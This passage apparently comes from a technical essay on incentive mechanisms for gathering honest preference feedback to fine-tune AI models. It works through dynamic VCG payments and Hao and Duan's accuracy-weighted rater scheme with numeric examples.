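The platform estimates each user's attentiveness and trains only on labels from attentive users. If μ is 70 per cent, a fully attentive user chooses the better model 70 per cent of the time and a user who guesses chooses it 50 per cent of the time, so the platform needs a long record to tell them apart. If it kept everyone who chose the better model at least 13 times in 20, it would lose 23 per cent of fully attentive users and keep 13 per cent of those who guess.

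Cai and Li found that filtering labels improved a model trained on the rest. But their formula treats departures from the general preference as inattention. If a salesperson carefully chooses blunt answers and half of them come from the weaker model, the formula cannot distinguish the salesperson from someone choosing at random.

### Charges when conditions change

Overseers may learn what they want only by using a model, and this month's training can limit what the developer achieves next month. In 2010, Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended the Clarke charge to such settings with the dynamic pivot mechanism. In each period, the overseers report what they currently know, and the developer takes the action with the highest expected welfare, counting both present and future. Overseer i then pays

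$$p_{i,t}=W_{-i}(\theta_t)-\left[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a_t)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})\mid a_t\big]\right]$$

where θₜ is the current situation, including the latest reports, and aₜ is the chosen action. W₋ᵢ is the highest total value the other overseers could expect from that point on if i were absent, and δ is the weight on the next period. The charge covers both what the others lose now and what they can expect to lose later.

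Suppose the developer can tune the assistant for either legal or sales this month. Legal needs its version only this month, for a project worth 8. Sales values its own version at 5 in each of this month and next, but next month's value falls to 3 if the developer first has to undo legal's version. With δ set to 1, tuning for legal first is efficient because it yields 8 + 3 = 11, while tuning for sales first yields 5 + 5 = 10. Legal pays 10 − (0 + 3) = 7, of which 5 covers sales' loss this month and 2 covers its loss next month. If legal paid only the 5, it would also ask for the tuning when its project was worth 6, and the company would get 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 10.

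Legal keeps 8 − 7 = 1, which is what its presence adds to total welfare. Every honest overseer's expected utility equals her future contribution to welfare, so she has no reason to leave partway through if that contribution is never negative. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes the mechanism as efficient, individually rational and ex post truthful. Ex post truthfulness means honesty is best whatever the others know, as long as they are honest too. It is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness because an overseer's future utility depends on what the others report later.

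Like the original Clarke charge, these charges protect differing preferences, but they don't test whether an overseer's reasons are correct.

The dynamic pivot mechanism doesn't balance the budget. In 2013, Susan Athey and Ilya Segal published a mechanism that does, extending d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's idea. An overseer who reports new information receives the resulting change in the others' total expected gain, and the others supply the money. In the earlier example, where honesty is best only on average, sales' expected gain would be 2.5 if legal reported a value of 2 and zero if it reported 6. Sales' expected gain before the report was 1.25, so legal would receive 1.25 for reporting 2 and pay 1.25 for reporting 6.

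Using changes is essential when people report repeatedly. If legal is honest, the change from its next report averages zero whatever sales reported before, so sales can't use its earlier reports to reduce what it expects to owe legal. The balanced version makes honesty best on average, but it requires that one overseer's private information not directly influence the distribution of another's. Under further conditions, sufficiently patient overseers will follow the mechanism without outside enforcement.

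To calculate any of these payments, the developer must predict how each action changes future values. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* is one of several papers on learning such payments from experience. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), a seller repeats the process over many rounds and learns both the participants' values and how conditions change. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) instead uses existing records, and proves that the learned mechanism becomes efficient, individually rational and truthful as the data grow. When data are limited, participants may still gain by lying.

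W₋ᵢ is the hardest part to learn because it describes a course of action the developer normally doesn't take. Records of an assistant trained for three departments contain little evidence of how two of them would have fared over a year of training without the third. With fine-tuning, the developer would have to simulate a separate series of models for each department left out, not just one extra model.

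### Weighting raters by their record

When a platform can eventually check the answers, it can use influence as the reward instead of money. In the model of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, N raters give feedback over T rounds, for example once a week. In each round, every rater sees the same pairs of answers and reports the probability that the first answer in each pair is the better one. The platform averages the reports, giving more weight to some raters than to others, and trains the model on the result. After customers have used the model, it learns which answers they actually preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

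$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\,(1-\alpha L_i^t)$$

L is the average squared difference between the rater's probabilities and the results, which count as 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The step size α determines how quickly errors reduce a rater's weight. All weights fall over time, but accurate raters' weights fall more slowly.

The squared error keeps raters honest. A rater who believes that the first answer will win with probability 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1. A looser rule can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan's longer paper from May 2026, gives the example of a platform that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the result, 0.5 to other reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Under this rule, the same rater expects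 a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6 and 0.6 if she reports 0.8 or more.

Even Hedge, a standard learning rule that multiplies the weight by exp(−ηL), where L is the squared error, fails this test. With η set to 1, someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to keep 87.4 per cent of her weight if she reports 0.8 and 88.1 per cent if she reports 0.9. Hao and Duan's update avoids this because the new weight falls linearly with the error, so the report with the lowest expected error gives the highest expected weight.

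#### What the truthfulness claim covers

Hao and Duan claim that honesty maximises a rater's expected total weight over all the rounds. But their proof doesn't cover her share of the weights, which determines her influence. Suppose two raters start with equal weights and α is 0.4. One always reports 0.5, and the other believes the probability is 0.8. The second rater's expected share after one round is 50.83 per cent if she is honest and 50.85 per cent if she reports 0.76, so she gains a tiny amount by misreporting. Rupert Freeman and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2020 that compares each rater's error with the group's weighted average error. This keeps the total weight constant, and honesty maximises a rater's expected share in the next round.

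A more important omission is that the mathematical model ignores what raters want to do with their influence. Hao and Duan describe raters as trying to move the AI towards their own preferences, but in the mathematical model raters gain only from having weight. A sales employee who wants blunt answers could report honestly until the last round and then exaggerate as much as possible, because she has no later weight to lose. If she holds 60 per cent of the weight and reports 1 instead of 0.5, she raises the weighted average by 0.3.

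The same assumption explains the 2024 paper's unusual result that taking the median is not truthful. Hao and Duan argue that raters will converge on one arbitrary report so that each has an equal chance of being the median. The usual argument that the median is truthful assumes that people care where the median falls, not whose report it is.

#### The regret bound

The platform aims to do almost as well as if it had followed the most accurate rater from the beginning. Regret here means the platform's total squared error minus that rater's, not the gain from misreporting. Averaging all reports equally can leave a permanent gap. If one rater is always certain and right, and another always reports 0.5, their average misses by 0.25, a squared error of 0.0625 in every round.

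*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proves that, with the right step size, the weighted method's regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

In the proof, every error the platform makes reduces the total weight of all raters, but that total can't be smaller than the best rater's weight. The platform therefore can't make many more errors than the best rater.

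The average regret per round therefore approaches zero, but slowly. With five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is 0.12 per round. With 20 rounds it is 0.60, which is a weak guarantee because always reporting 0.5 would give a squared error of only 0.25. The bound falls below 0.25 after 116 rounds, or more than two years of weekly updates.

Two further results in the 2026 paper concern new raters and faulty checks. A newcomer who is consistently more accurate than an established rater will overtake her in expected weight. The maximum number of rounds this takes depends on the gaps in their weights and accuracy. If the newcomer starts with a tenth of the weight and has an average squared error 0.2 lower, it takes up to 216 rounds with the step size for five raters and 500 rounds. If the platform's checks are wrong with probability ε, the best report moves by at most ε, and the average regret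 rises by at most 2ε. For example, a rater who believes the probability is 0.9 should report 0.82 when one check in ten is wrong.

In another version of the method, the platform draws only one rater per round, with probability proportional to her weight, and updates only her weight. Regret still grows no faster than √T, but learning takes longer.

#### The experiments

In 2024, Hao and Duan simulated raters in a task where a model summarised Reddit posts. They drew the raters' preferences and the correct results at random. With five raters and 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. In a simulation with 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero under their method but not under the mean or median.

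The 2026 paper repeats the simulation with five raters of very different accuracy. After 500 rounds, the best rater had more than 90 per cent of the weight. When the platform received feedback from only one rater per round, the best rater's chance of selection was still only about 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds.

Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy or idle. The raters were radio receivers of varying quality, and the data covered about 500,000 transmissions. In each of 20 rounds, the model trained on 20,000 examples and answered 5,000 test questions. The weighted method had the highest win rate for every size of GPT-2 they tried, ahead of the median, Hedge and three other methods.

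The win rate counts questions that the trained model gets right and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't subtract questions that training made the model get wrong, so it can overstate the improvement. The beliefs came from recorded radio measurements, so the experiment also can't show whether people would report honestly to gain influence.

### Accuracy or differing preferences

The platform can later check whether a radio channel was busy or a road was jammed, but it cannot check a preference for hedged answers this way. Suppose customers prefer blunt answers 70 per cent of the time. A salesperson who reports 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while a lawyer who reports her own preference, a 0.1 chance of choosing the blunt answer, has an expected error of 0.57. With the step size for five raters and 500 rounds, her weight ends up at less than one ten-thousandth of the salesperson's.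 Hao and Duan's method thus rewards accurate predictions of what customers will prefer, and gives almost no weight to careful raters with minority preferences or to careless raters.

The lawyer can keep her influence by predicting what customers want instead of saying what she wants. This is sensible if the developer is asking about customers, but it gives the developer no information about her own preferences.

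A developer could follow Coyne's advice by scoring raters' accuracy on factual questions and charging departments for influence on matters of preference. But a department's factual reports can affect decisions in which it has a stake. Suppose the developer will choose the fast style if the sales department reports at least a 50 per cent chance that hedging drives customers away, and this style is worth 5 to sales whether or not hedging does so. If sales believes the chance is 30 per cent, reporting 50 per cent lowers its expected quadratic score by 0.2² = 0.04, so the developer must multiply the score by at least 125 to deter the lie. If sales believes the chance is 49 per cent, the multiplier must be at least 50,000. The developer can get honest answers to such questions for much less money from raters with nothing at stake.
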